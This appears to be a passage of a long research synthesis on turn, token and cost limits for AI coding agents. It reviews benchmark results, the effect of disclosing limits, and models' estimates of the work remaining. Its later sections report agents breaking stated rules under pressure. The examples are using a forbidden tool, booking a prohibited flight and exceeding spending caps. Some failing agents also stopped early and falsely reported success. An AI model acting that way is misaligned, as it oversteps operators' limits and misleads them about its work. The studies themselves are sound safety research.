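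On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work week may not be strictly comparable to the earlier twelve hours, because a new set of tasks can change what the horizon measures, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it revised the set in January. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom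 America, 2026).

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's figures greatly overstate what agents manage on real research work, because benchmarks favor tasks that a program can grade. Naam relies partly on OpenAI's internal data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. These estimates suggest that agents reach a 50% success rate on tasks that would take a person a few hours at most, far short of a week. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over and may have handed over harder ones as the models improved. Still, it is good evidence that a benchmark horizon doesn't carry over directly to everyday work. OpenAI and METR both measure tasks in human hours,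 so an operator can't set a time limit from either's figures. To set one, the operator needs to know how long agents took on similar tasks.

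## What happens to success and cost when the limit is tightened?

An operator who knows how long agents usually take on a certain kind of task still needs to know how much money a lower limit would save and how many tasks it would leave unfinished. For turn limits, the most direct evidence comes from *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026), in which two ByteDance researchers ran the company's open-source coding agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real requests for bug fixes and new features in open-source software. The agent gets the request and the project's code and has to produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. A patch solves the task if it passes the tests that come with it.

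### Turn limits on a hundred coding tasks

Gao and Peng let three models work without a turn limit and recorded how many turns each task took. They then ran the tasks again with limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's turn counts. The limits were 44, 52 and 64 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet, about 39, 50 and 66 for GPT 4.1, and about 19, 28 and 44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After every tool result, the harness also showed the model how many turns it had left, so the experiment tests a limit and a warning together.

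In two other settings, the agent started with one limit and, if it ran out of turns, received a single extension to the next percentile. The table gives the solve rate and total cost across all 100 tasks.

| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
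| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70%, $387 | 64%, $98 | 59%, $174 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64%, $324 | 55%, $78 | 57%, $123 |

All three models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. The solve rates in the table are therefore poor measures of what the models could do. These flaws affect comparisons of one model under different limits less, because a task with a broken test tends to fail at every limit.

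Gao and Peng recommend setting the limit at the 75th percentile. This cut the cost by 24% for Claude, 38% for GPT 4.1 and 68% for Gemini. Claude's solve rate fell by four points and GPT 4.1's by five, while Gemini's rose by two. The researchers take Gemini's gain as a sign that moderate urgency can make a model work better, but the gain is only two tasks, and each cell of the table rests on one run per task. When the researchers reran a task that Gemini had failed without a limit, Gemini solved it in four of ten new runs, also without a limit. With outcomes that variable, a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance, though the savings are too large to be explained that way.

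Gemini's bill fell much more than its turn count. Total turns dropped by 28%, but input tokens dropped by 65%, because a limit removes the last turns of the longest runs, which carry the most context. Google's pricing widened the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro cost twice as much per input token once a prompt passed 200,000 tokens. At the lower rate, the unlimited runs would have cost $343 instead of $408. The bill under the 75th-percentile limit exactly matches the cost at the lower rate, so apparently no prompt passed 200,000 tokens.

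Gao and Peng switched prompt caching off, which makes late turns look more expensive than they are for most operators. A turn limit will probably save a smaller share of the bill for operators who use caching.

At the tightest limit, Claude and GPT 4.1 lost 15 and 13 points, but Gemini fell from 63% to 26% and produced no patch on 63 of the 100 tasks. Gao and Peng call this a "threshold effect" and contrast it with the "graceful degradation" of the other two. Part of the difference comes from how they set the limits. Gemini's run lengths vary more, so its 25th percentile is only two thirds of its median, compared with 85% for Claude, and a limit at that percentile cut a larger share of a typical Gemini run.

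The harness also matters. In this one, an agent that runs out of turns before declaring the task finished leaves an empty patch. SWE-agent, an academic research harness, instead submits whatever edits the agent has made when a limit ends the run, as *SWE-smith* (2025) describes.

The savings at tight limits are less certain because Gao and Peng's totals may not include retries. Their rules let an agent that produced no patch try the task again, up to three attempts in all. Three attempts of 19 turns on 63 tasks would come to almost 3,600 turns, but they report a total of 1,749 for that cell. Either the agent got no retries after running out of turns, or the totals leave the retries out, in which case the tight limits saved less than the table suggests.

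Gao and Peng describe the one-time extension as "unequivocally superior" to a fixed limit, and their results support this for cost. The extension was 6% to 24% cheaper than a fixed limit with the same maximum, and the number of tasks solved differed by at most three in either direction. The saving more likely comes from agents working differently when they see fewer turns remaining. Gao and Peng instead argue that a fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks, which can't be quite right, since an agent that finishes in 30 turns pays for 30 whether the limit is 52 or 64.

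### Cost limits applied after the fact

*TESTEVO-BENCH* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) looked at cost limits on another kind of software work, writing and updating tests after code changes. The benchmark contains 746 tasks that require new tests and 509 that require updates to old ones, all taken from the history of open-source Java projects. Four combinations of harness and model attempted them with a budget of about three dollars per task. The table gives the share of individual tests that succeeded, with new tests first and updated tests second.

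| Harness and model | $3 | $1 | $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 71%, 86% | 44%, 55% | 22%, 14% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 60%, 73% | 19%, 18% | 3%, 1% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71%, 87% | 70%, 86% | 59%, 63% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64%, 86% | 59%, 80% | 49%, 58% |

Claude Code and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) did equally well under a three-dollar limit, but when the limit was one dollar, Claude Code lost more than a third of its successes and Gemini CLI lost almost none. This is mostly because Claude Code normally spends more. Tasks that called for new tests cost it $0.88 on average, compared with $0.33 for Gemini CLI, so a one-dollar limit cut off 31% of Claude Code's tasks and 2% of Gemini CLI's. The most expensive combination, SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.7, averaged $1.77 and lost over two thirds of its successes. How tight a dollar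 limit is depends on the agent's habits and prices, so ranking these agents under a one-dollar limit would largely rank them by cost.

However, Wang and colleagues ran each agent with the three-dollar budget, not a one-dollar limit, and afterwards counted every task that had cost more than a dollar as a failure. This assumes that an agent stopped at one dollar would have had nothing to hand in. It might have written a good test for eighty cents and spent the rest on checking it. It might also have worked more economically if it had known about the limit.

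Gao and Peng did both a recount and a rerun, and the rerun gave higher solve rates. For the recount, they took the runs without a limit and counted those longer than the 25th percentile as failures, which gave solve rates of 24% for Claude, 20% for Gemini and 24% for GPT 4.1. When they reran the agents under that limit, with the countdown, the rates were 60%, 26% and 49%. The lower figures for *TESTEVO-BENCH* are therefore best read as pessimistic estimates, at least for agents that know their limit.

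### Whether three repairs are enough

Many programming tools use a simpler loop than a full agent. A program asks a model for code, tests the result and, if the test fails, sends back the errors and asks for a repair. The programmer usually caps repairs at three or five, often without evidence for either number. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, allowed ten repairs and measured completion after each. They tested six workflows with three inexpensive models. The workflows covered writing code, writing tests and translating programs into another language.

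Completion rose steeply at first and then flattened in every workflow. If one compounds their average gains, three repairs reached at least 96% of the ten-repair result in five of the six workflows, and five repairs reached about 98% or more. The exception was the plainest setup, a chat in which the model writes tests and gets the errors back. There, three repairs reached only about 79% of the final result and five about 95%. (These shares are approximate, because averages over three models don't compound exactly.)

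Much of the gain from the first repair comes from the information it gives the model. Kiecker and colleagues ran one code-writing tool with and without the tests in the first prompt. Without them, the first repair multiplied the number of completed tasks almost tenfold, because the model was seeing for the first time what the code had to do, while with them it added 5%. Later repairs probably add little because the model mostly sees errors it has already failed to fix.

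This finding doesn't justify a limit of three or four turns, since an agent may use many turns to read files and run commands between one version of its code and the next. Kiecker and colleagues also ran most configurations only once, and they suggest that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

### Why long runs so often fail

Gao and Peng's recount also shows how closely run length is associated with failure when there is no limit. It gives the number of unlimited runs that had ended by each percentile and how many of those had solved the task. Subtracting each row from the next gives the solve rate for each quarter of the runs, ordered by length.

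| Runs without a limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 24 of 27 solved | 20 of 27 | 24 of 29 |
| Second quarter | 22 of 25 | 19 of 24 | 16 of 23 |
| Third quarter | 17 of 23 | 15 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| Longest quarter | 12 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Claude solved 89% of the tasks in its shortest runs and 48% of those in its longest. Hard tasks take longer than easy ones, so this gap does not establish that agents get worse as a run goes on, or that a limit would do no harm because the long runs were failing anyway.

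A calculation shows how strong this selection effect can be. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance per turn of solving each of 70 easy tasks and a 1% chance per turn of solving each of 30 hard ones. After n turns, 0.95ⁿ of the easy tasks and 0.99ⁿ of the hard ones are still unsolved. The agent solves about half of the 100 tasks in the first 20 turns. After 50 turns, about 5 easy tasks and 18 hard ones are left, so hard tasks have gone from 30% of the total to 77%. In the next 20 turns, the agent solves only 29% of what remains. Its chance per turn of solving any given task stayed the same throughout, and each extra turn still increased the expected number of tasks solved.

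Real agents can also do worse as a run goes on. Gao and Peng describe a bug in a Python mathematics library that Gemini, running without a limit, failed to fix in 82 turns. It misread the first error message and repeatedly rewrote the same code, and each rewrite caused new errors that it had to repair. Under the 75th-percentile limit, it found the cause and fixed the bug in 35 turns. In ten repeats of each setup, the agent succeeded eight times with the limit and four times without it. The researchers say this difference isn't statistically significant, so the case shows how a run can go wrong but doesn't prove that a limit prevents it.

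Comparing several runs on the same task helps separate hard tasks from bad runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues had eight models attempt all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified four times each in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and ranked the four runs on each problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off, although the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. These runs are long partly because they are going badly, since an agent that starts in the wrong place needs more turns to recover, if it recovers at all.

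Agents also keep working on problems they can't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that all eight models solved with 100 that none of them solved. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved problems, with increases of less than half a million for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 and about two million for Kimi-K2. The researchers suggest that models lack a reliable way to recognize a task they can't do, so they keep exploring and rereading. A limit helps most with a model like Kimi-K2, which was also the least accurate and most expensive of the eight.

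The share of failures that come from limits has varied with the model. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the harness, sorts 248 failed runs by cause. About half had produced a wrong or too narrow solution, and 23% had failed to recover from a botched edit. Running out of budget while apparently on the right track was a separate category. In *SWE-smith*, 53% of the failures of a small model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, were associated with limits on the run. Such failures were rare for the stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the small model ended its own runs, 60% of its solutions were correct, compared with 63% for Claude.

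The same comparison shows why run length is a poor measure of an agent's strength. Claude averaged 29.1 steps on the tasks it solved, and the small model averaged 24.9 on the tasks it solved. On the tasks that both solved, the averages were 25.6 and 24.8. Most of the gap arose because Claude also solved harder tasks, which take longer. On a given task, a longer run is weak evidence that an agent is stronger, and it may well mean that the agent is having trouble.

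Some failing runs end early. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine recent models chains of 5 to 15 large programming requests. Each request builds on the agent's own earlier code and has a time limit of two to four hours. Even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed only 18.5% of the chains it attempted. The failing agents often stopped early and reported success, having checked their work only against their own expectations. For such runs, lowering the limit would save little, and raising it would rarely lead to success.

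Expert estimates and models' own predictions are both poor ways to identify in advance which tasks need a high limit. In Bai and colleagues' data, experts' estimates of difficulty correlate only loosely with token use, and about 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under fifteen minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. When the researchers asked the models to predict their own token use, the best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and all the models guessed too low. An extension of the kind that Gao and Peng tested avoids this problem because it needs no forecast.

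### Longer tasks and larger budgets

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are short by the standards of late 2026, and on longer tasks success keeps rising with the budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On the institute's own security exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of ten million tokens or more, and some needed fifty million. No model completed one long exercise, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about twenty hours, until the budget reached at least thirty million tokens.

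These UK AISI curves show the cumulative share of tasks solved by the time an agent had used a given number of tokens, so they can't fall as the budget grows. They do show that agents keep solving more tasks at high token counts. That doesn't happen on every benchmark. On HealthBench, which tests models on medical questions, every model reached a plateau within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that more budget helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an attack, and does little where feedback is weak or missing.

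In an earlier analysis of its security exercises, UK AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. If going from one million to two million tokens adds five points, gaining the next five takes another two million, and the five after that another four million. An operator who halves a generous limit therefore loses only a few points and may save a lot of money, which fits what Gao and Peng found on much shorter tasks.

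Evidence from UK AISI suggests that a tight limit removes the longest tasks first and leaves the short ones almost untouched. It found that the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task rises with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. Tasks vary widely around this trend, and the data cover only security and software tasks. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of security task they complete 80% of the time from about two hours to fourteen.

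Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a limit that reduced success only slightly last year may reduce it more now. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest of these exercises, which go up to twelve hours, within 2.5 million tokens. That is hard to reconcile with the later estimate of a two-hour horizon at the same budget, unless that estimate describes the general trend and not the very best models.

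A limit reduces what an agent gets done only if it stops runs that would otherwise have continued. The same limit can stop many runs in one harness and few in another. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had six models write engineering simulation code in two harnesses, both with limits of two million tokens, 200 turns and two hours. In a minimal harness that could only run code and submit it, 9 of 510 attempts ended at a token or time limit. In OpenHands, which also offers web browsing, planning and subagents, 83 of 510 did.

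On a task to simulate how a material comes apart along a seam, Kimi K3 succeeded in all five attempts when it wrote the code in a single response without tools. In OpenHands, it reached its limit of two million tokens in all five attempts and never submitted anything that Hamdi and colleagues could evaluate. A higher limit might have allowed some of those runs to succeed. On a different task, GPT-5.6 Luna also went from five successes to none in OpenHands, but all five of its runs there ended on their own with a wrong answer, so a higher limit would not have changed the result.

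## Does telling an agent its limit change what it does?

A harness can stop an agent at turn 50 without the model knowing about the limit, so an operator decides both where to set the limit and whether to disclose it. An undisclosed limit can affect a run only by ending it, while a disclosed one might also change what the agent does before then. The agent might drop a hopeless approach sooner or hand in what it has, but it might also skip a check or take a shortcut that the operator has forbidden.

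### Why the best action depends on the time left

The theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) analyzes tasks that end after a fixed number of steps. In one, a car in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine slots ahead. At each step the driver can stay in the queue, which moves the car up a slot 50% of the time, or overtake, which moves it up 80% of the time but causes a collision 10% of the time. Only reaching the exit earns a reward.

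Suppose the car is one slot from the exit. The table gives the driver's chance of reaching it after each choice, assuming the best possible play from then on.

| Steps left | Stay in the queue now | Overtake now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 90% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 89% |

With two steps left, staying gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, because a driver who fails to move up can still overtake on the last step. Overtaking at once gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, because a collision rules out a second try. On the last step, overtaking is clearly better, at 0.8 against 0.5. With a very tight deadline, overtaking is better at every step. A driver nine slots away with nine steps left has to advance every time, and has a 13% chance of doing so by always overtaking but a 0.2% chance by always staying.

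An agent that can't see how much time is left can't switch at the right moment. It has to treat the position one slot from the exit the same way with one step left as with three. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a problem partially observable, because the agent lacks a fact that determines what happens next. Its training feedback is also inconsistent, since the same move in the same position sometimes leads to a later reward and sometimes to nothing. When Pardo and colleagues trained agents on the queue, the one that could see the remaining time learned to vary its mix of moves accordingly. The others learned a fixed mix for each position, which differed from one training run to the next.

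How much this knowledge helps depends on the task. One slot from the exit, a driver who always overtakes succeeds 80%, 88% and 89% of the time with one, two and three steps left, which is within about six percentage points of the best play. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can wait for no reward or jump into a trap, which earns one point for the jump and then loses a point on every step until time runs out. Jumping on the last step earns a total of 1, but jumping with ten steps left earns 1 − 9 = −8. An agent that can't see the clock does best never to jump, and so earns nothing.

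The same researchers gave agents the remaining time on 19 simulated control tasks, many of them involving walking robots, and performance improved on several. A one-legged robot, rewarded mainly for distance, learned to hop along and then throw itself forward as time ran out. This makes sense if the task ends at the time limit, but if the simulation continued, the robot would end up on the ground. For tasks that have no real end and are cut off only for convenience during training, Pardo and colleagues train the agent as if the task continued past the limit. A robot trained this way in 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps.

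Limits on software agents are ambiguous in the same way, because an operator can often resume a run that reached its limit. Making an untested edit on the last turn is a good choice for a coding agent if a grader scores the file at that moment, but a poor one if a programmer resumes the session the next morning and assumes the edit works.

An agent that stops at a certain point may also ignore losses that come after it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant with one answer left to give, whose user has 10 points of goodwill left and will leave when it runs out. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 20, for an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and otherwise loses 100, for an average gain of 4.5. The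 moderate answer is better for the user. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so the moderate answer is worth 8 to it and the detailed one 9, and it picks the detailed one. With many rounds still to come, the same kind of agent may be too cautious, because it would lose every later reward if goodwill ran out. The budget in this example is goodwill, not turns, but the same reasoning applies to any agent that optimizes a score that stops counting when the run ends.

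All of this describes the best action for an agent that maximizes a known reward. A language model gets its task and its limit in words, and only an experiment can show whether it adjusts its behavior to that limit.

### The limit against an unrelated sentence

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful experiment so far, with 5,835 runs on two sets of short program-repair tasks. The agent received a faulty program and returned a complete corrected one. It then learned how many hidden tests the program passed and could try again, for up to ten turns. The main model was a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, which anyone can download and run.

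The researchers measured how many tokens a first attempt usually uses and set token limits at about one, two and four times that number. Their main comparison used the middle limit, 1,532 tokens, on 136 tasks. They ran each task four times under each of five conditions, or 544 runs per condition.

| Condition | Solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
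| Limit stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Limit enforced silently | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Limit enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Limit enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the limit silently lowered the success rate by 20.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per solved task about twelvefold. Most of that reduction came from runs that were failing anyway. A quarter of the runs without a limit continued until they hit a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens. Since the average was about 10,000 tokens per run, that quarter must have used most of the total. Because the ceiling also restricted the "no limit" runs, the researchers warn that 20 points may understate the loss. On the smaller set of tasks, the solve rate rose from 63.0% with one attempt's worth of tokens to 70.8% with two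 and 82.4% with four.

The unrelated sentence serves as a placebo, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change what a model writes. It was about as long as the sentence announcing the limit and described the task as one of a batch of automated repair evaluations. Announcing the limit gained 4.4 points over the silent limit, with a confidence interval that excludes zero, but the placebo gained 7.2. Without the placebo, the 4.4-point gain might have been taken as evidence that agents plan better when they know their budget. Announcing the limit did 2.8 points worse than the placebo, with an interval from −6.2 to +0.7, so the data are consistent with no effect and suggest that any benefit is small.

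Nabi and colleagues think that the content of the added sentence hardly matters. They tested only one placebo, though, and it mentions an evaluation, which they acknowledge might have changed the model's behavior. If it did, the 2.8-point difference was not measured against a neutral sentence, and the announcement may have helped a little. The same doubt applies to the 2.9-point gain from stating a limit without enforcing it, because that condition had no placebo of its own.

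Other versions of the message did no better. A small early test had suggested that announcing the tightest limit helped by 7.4 points, but in a larger follow-up with 408 runs per condition it did 4.2 points worse than the placebo, with an interval (−8.1 to −0.2) that only just excludes zero. Agents shown a countdown of remaining tokens on every turn had a solve rate of 58.0%, compared with 58.7% for agents shown a meaningless line just as often. Other wordings, including a warning that the attempt would end if the agent exceeded its budget, scored between 54.3% and 58.7%. With only 138 runs each, the comparisons for the countdown and the wordings can't rule out modest effects.

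The agent may have had little use for the information in this setting. Every turn was a complete attempt, and the agent couldn't spend turns reading files or running its own tests, so it had no such steps to cut. The tasks were also single functions, and the second model, a smaller one, solved 11.1% of its tasks without a limit and none with one. The researchers had planned to test stronger commercial models on repository-sized problems but didn't have the budget. A model also can't reliably count its tokens, though it can count its turns exactly. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with limits on turns, where telling the agent its limit may give it something it can use.

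Gao and Peng's experiment comes closer to that setting, but they showed the agent a countdown of turns in every limited condition, so the effect of the reminder can't be separated from that of the limit. Indirect evidence suggests that the reminder mattered. With the countdown, Claude 4 Sonnet solved far more tasks under the tightest limit than it did within the same number of turns with no limit, whereas a silent limit should leave the two figures about equal. The countdown is the obvious explanation, although retries after a run without a patch might account for part of the gap. Settling the question would take two more conditions, one with a silent limit and one with a meaningless line after each tool result.

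### Whether agents know how much they still need

Knowing that 1,532 tokens remain helps an agent only if it can estimate how many the task will take. Models do this badly before they start. Bai and colleagues found that all eight models they tested underestimated their own token use. An agent could still learn as it works that a task is larger than it looked. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* by asking for a new estimate at every turn.

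Researchers first recorded each model's complete runs. They then replayed every run up to each turn, added a summary of the tokens used so far, and asked the same model how many more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. A range earned points only if it contained the true amount, and narrower ranges earned more. If a run had 10,000 tokens to go, a range of 8,000 to 11,000 scored 0.7, but a range of 8,000 to 18,000 scored nothing because its width equaled the number of tokens remaining.

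Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, fixed real bugs from SWE-bench, solved box-pushing puzzles, answered questions by searching, and managed a simulated warehouse with a budget of money, time and space. On the successful bug-fixing runs, the models' estimated ranges contained the true amount 44.3% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30.3% for Opus 4.7 and 6.5% for Qwen3-235B. The models that were better at fixing bugs weren't consistently better at estimating. Opus 4.7 fixed the most bugs, while GPT-5.2 Instant, which gave the most accurate ranges, fixed the second fewest.

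The estimates were too low more often than too high in all twenty combinations of model and task. On runs that eventually failed, the models still judged success possible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the tokens had been used, and they changed their assessment sharply only in the last fifth of the run. An agent this optimistic will usually see its limit as generous until it is almost used up, which may be one reason why announcing the limit has so little effect.

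The estimates are still good enough to act on. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the harness ended a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible. This would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most but was the most likely to give up on a run that would have succeeded. Opus 4.7 would have saved the least and made the fewest such mistakes. Stopping early would have saved almost nothing on the search questions because those runs were so short.

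These savings don't count the extra model call needed to ask the question on every turn. They also depend on asking the model directly while it isn't working on the task. Nobody asked Nabi's agents whether they could still finish, so an operator can't assume that a model told its limit would make the same judgment without being asked. After training on examples, a small model's accuracy at judging feasibility on the puzzles rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but its ranges contained the true amount only 47% of the time even after further training.

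### Whether pressure changes conduct

In the queue of cars, the dangerous move becomes the best one when time runs short. An agent with one turn left and three required checks to run is in a similar position. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, describe this as a choice between failing the task and skipping the checks. They list strict step budgets as a source of pressure on agents, along with broken tools and urgent users. However, experiments on conduct have mostly applied pressure through messages or the task itself, and have not varied a real turn limit.

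*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, put twelve models through 5,874 simulated tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-copying by AI systems. Each task offers a safe tool and a forbidden one. The instructions prohibit the forbidden tool by name and describe the harm it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in its request. The agent can keep trying the safe tool, give up, or use the forbidden tool, which works.

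If the agent doesn't use the forbidden tool, it gets up to twelve messages of increasing pressure, with up to twelve turns after each. Each task uses one kind of pressure, such as threatened financial loss, scarce resources or lack of time. In the lack-of-time tasks, the messages shorten the deadline from more than six months to less than an hour and raise the stakes of missing it. The table gives the share of tasks in which a model used the forbidden tool at any point.

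| Model | Before any pressure | With time pressure | Average of all six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 79.0% |
| Average of all twelve models | 18.6% | 46.4% | 46.9% |

The increase is large, but the pressure may not have caused all of it. The figures before pressure cover one round of up to twelve turns, and the figures under pressure cover as many as thirteen rounds, all with a safe tool that never works. An agent with the same small chance of giving in each round would score higher over thirteen rounds even if the messages meant nothing. If that chance is q and the rounds are independent, the share is

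1 − (1 − q)¹³

which comes to 25% for o3, 38% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 47% for GPT-4o. The first two are well above what these models actually did under pressure, and the third is almost exactly what GPT-4o did. Real rounds aren't independent, because a model that refuses a task once will probably refuse it again, so repetition alone would add less than the formula suggests. But only a control with neutral messages could separate the two, and Sehwag and colleagues had none. It is the same gap that Nabi's placebo filled. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the formula gives only 39%, half of what the model did, so the messages almost certainly mattered there.

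More than 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages prompted them. But the first and mildest message accounted for about 23% of the violations on average, more than any later one. Violations declined afterwards partly because the tasks on which a model gives in easily were gone after the first rounds. Still, a distant deadline seems an unlikely reason to break a rule, and a bare request to continue might have had a similar effect.

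Time pressure was also no worse than other kinds, averaging 46.4% when the averages for all six kinds ranged from 42.8% to 49.0%. For some models, the name of the forbidden tool mattered more than any deadline. Pressure raised the share of tasks in which OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool from 7.8% to 15.8%. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, that share rose to 59.3%.

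Jiang and Tang tested a more direct conflict between rules and goals. One of their agents had to get a user to Tokyo by nine in the morning under a rule that forbade air travel. It searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, tried again, and then decided to book a flight as an exception. Without the urgent wording, the agent also failed to find a train that would arrive in time, but it explained that no permitted route was available.

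Across their tests, the share of rules followed fell from 71.1% under low pressure to 54.5% under high pressure for GPT-4o, and from 69.2% to 46.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's success at the tasks rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, partly because the researchers counted a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to achieve it. Gemini's success fell even though it broke more rules. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations didn't help. Hiding the urgent messages and tool failures from the planning model reduced Gemini's loss of compliance from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's only from 16.6 to 14.6. High pressure here combines urgency with rules that stand in the way of the goal, which is a much stronger push than a line saying that ten turns remain.

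Newer models break rules even when they aren't hurried. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tests eight models as agents in simulated economic settings, with limits on what they may do. The agents broke the rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases, depending on the model, even when nobody asked them to. Under pressure from another character in the simulation, the rate rose for five models but fell from 11.4% to 9.4% for GPT-5.4 and from 10.1% to 7.8% for GLM-5. Every model refused when asked outright to exceed a spending or risk cap, but several exceeded it when they were just given a target for returns. A goal that is hard to reach within the rules may therefore matter more than a deadline, and tightening a turn limit without reducing the task makes the goal harder to reach.

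A tight limit could also improve conduct, because long runs make agents worse at following rules too. In a preliminary test with a travel-planning benchmark, Jiang and Tang extended runs from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than fifty, without urgent messages or human corrections. The models satisfied fewer constraints in the longer runs, and the drop was larger for explicit requirements, such as the user's budget, than for common-sense ones. An agent limited to 20 steps has less time to lose track of its instructions, but if it knows about the limit, it may have a reason to cut corners as it gets close.

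## Does the number of actions measure how hard an agent optimizes?

An agent under a tight limit finishes fewer tasks, but it isn't necessarily optimizing less hard. It may have found the right answer and run out of turns before it could hand it in. Comparing optimization with a count of actions requires a number for optimization, and Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, provides one:

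bits of optimization = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good)

Here P is the probability under a reference distribution, which describes what happens when nothing is steering the outcome. An outcome scores 10 bits if only one case in 1,024 would match or beat it, and about 20 bits if only one in a million would. Each extra bit halves P.

The formula doesn't include the number of actions. One commenter on the post objected that the measure makes no reference to the number of trials. In a later discussion, *how to measure optimisation power*, a participant replies that the measure already accounts for resources such as computing time and memory, because an AI that spends all its time calculating and achieves nothing scores zero. This is true only in that a shortage of resources lowers the score when it worsens the result. Two agents that reach the same outcome get the same score, even if one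 made two tool calls and the other two hundred.

### The goal and the reference

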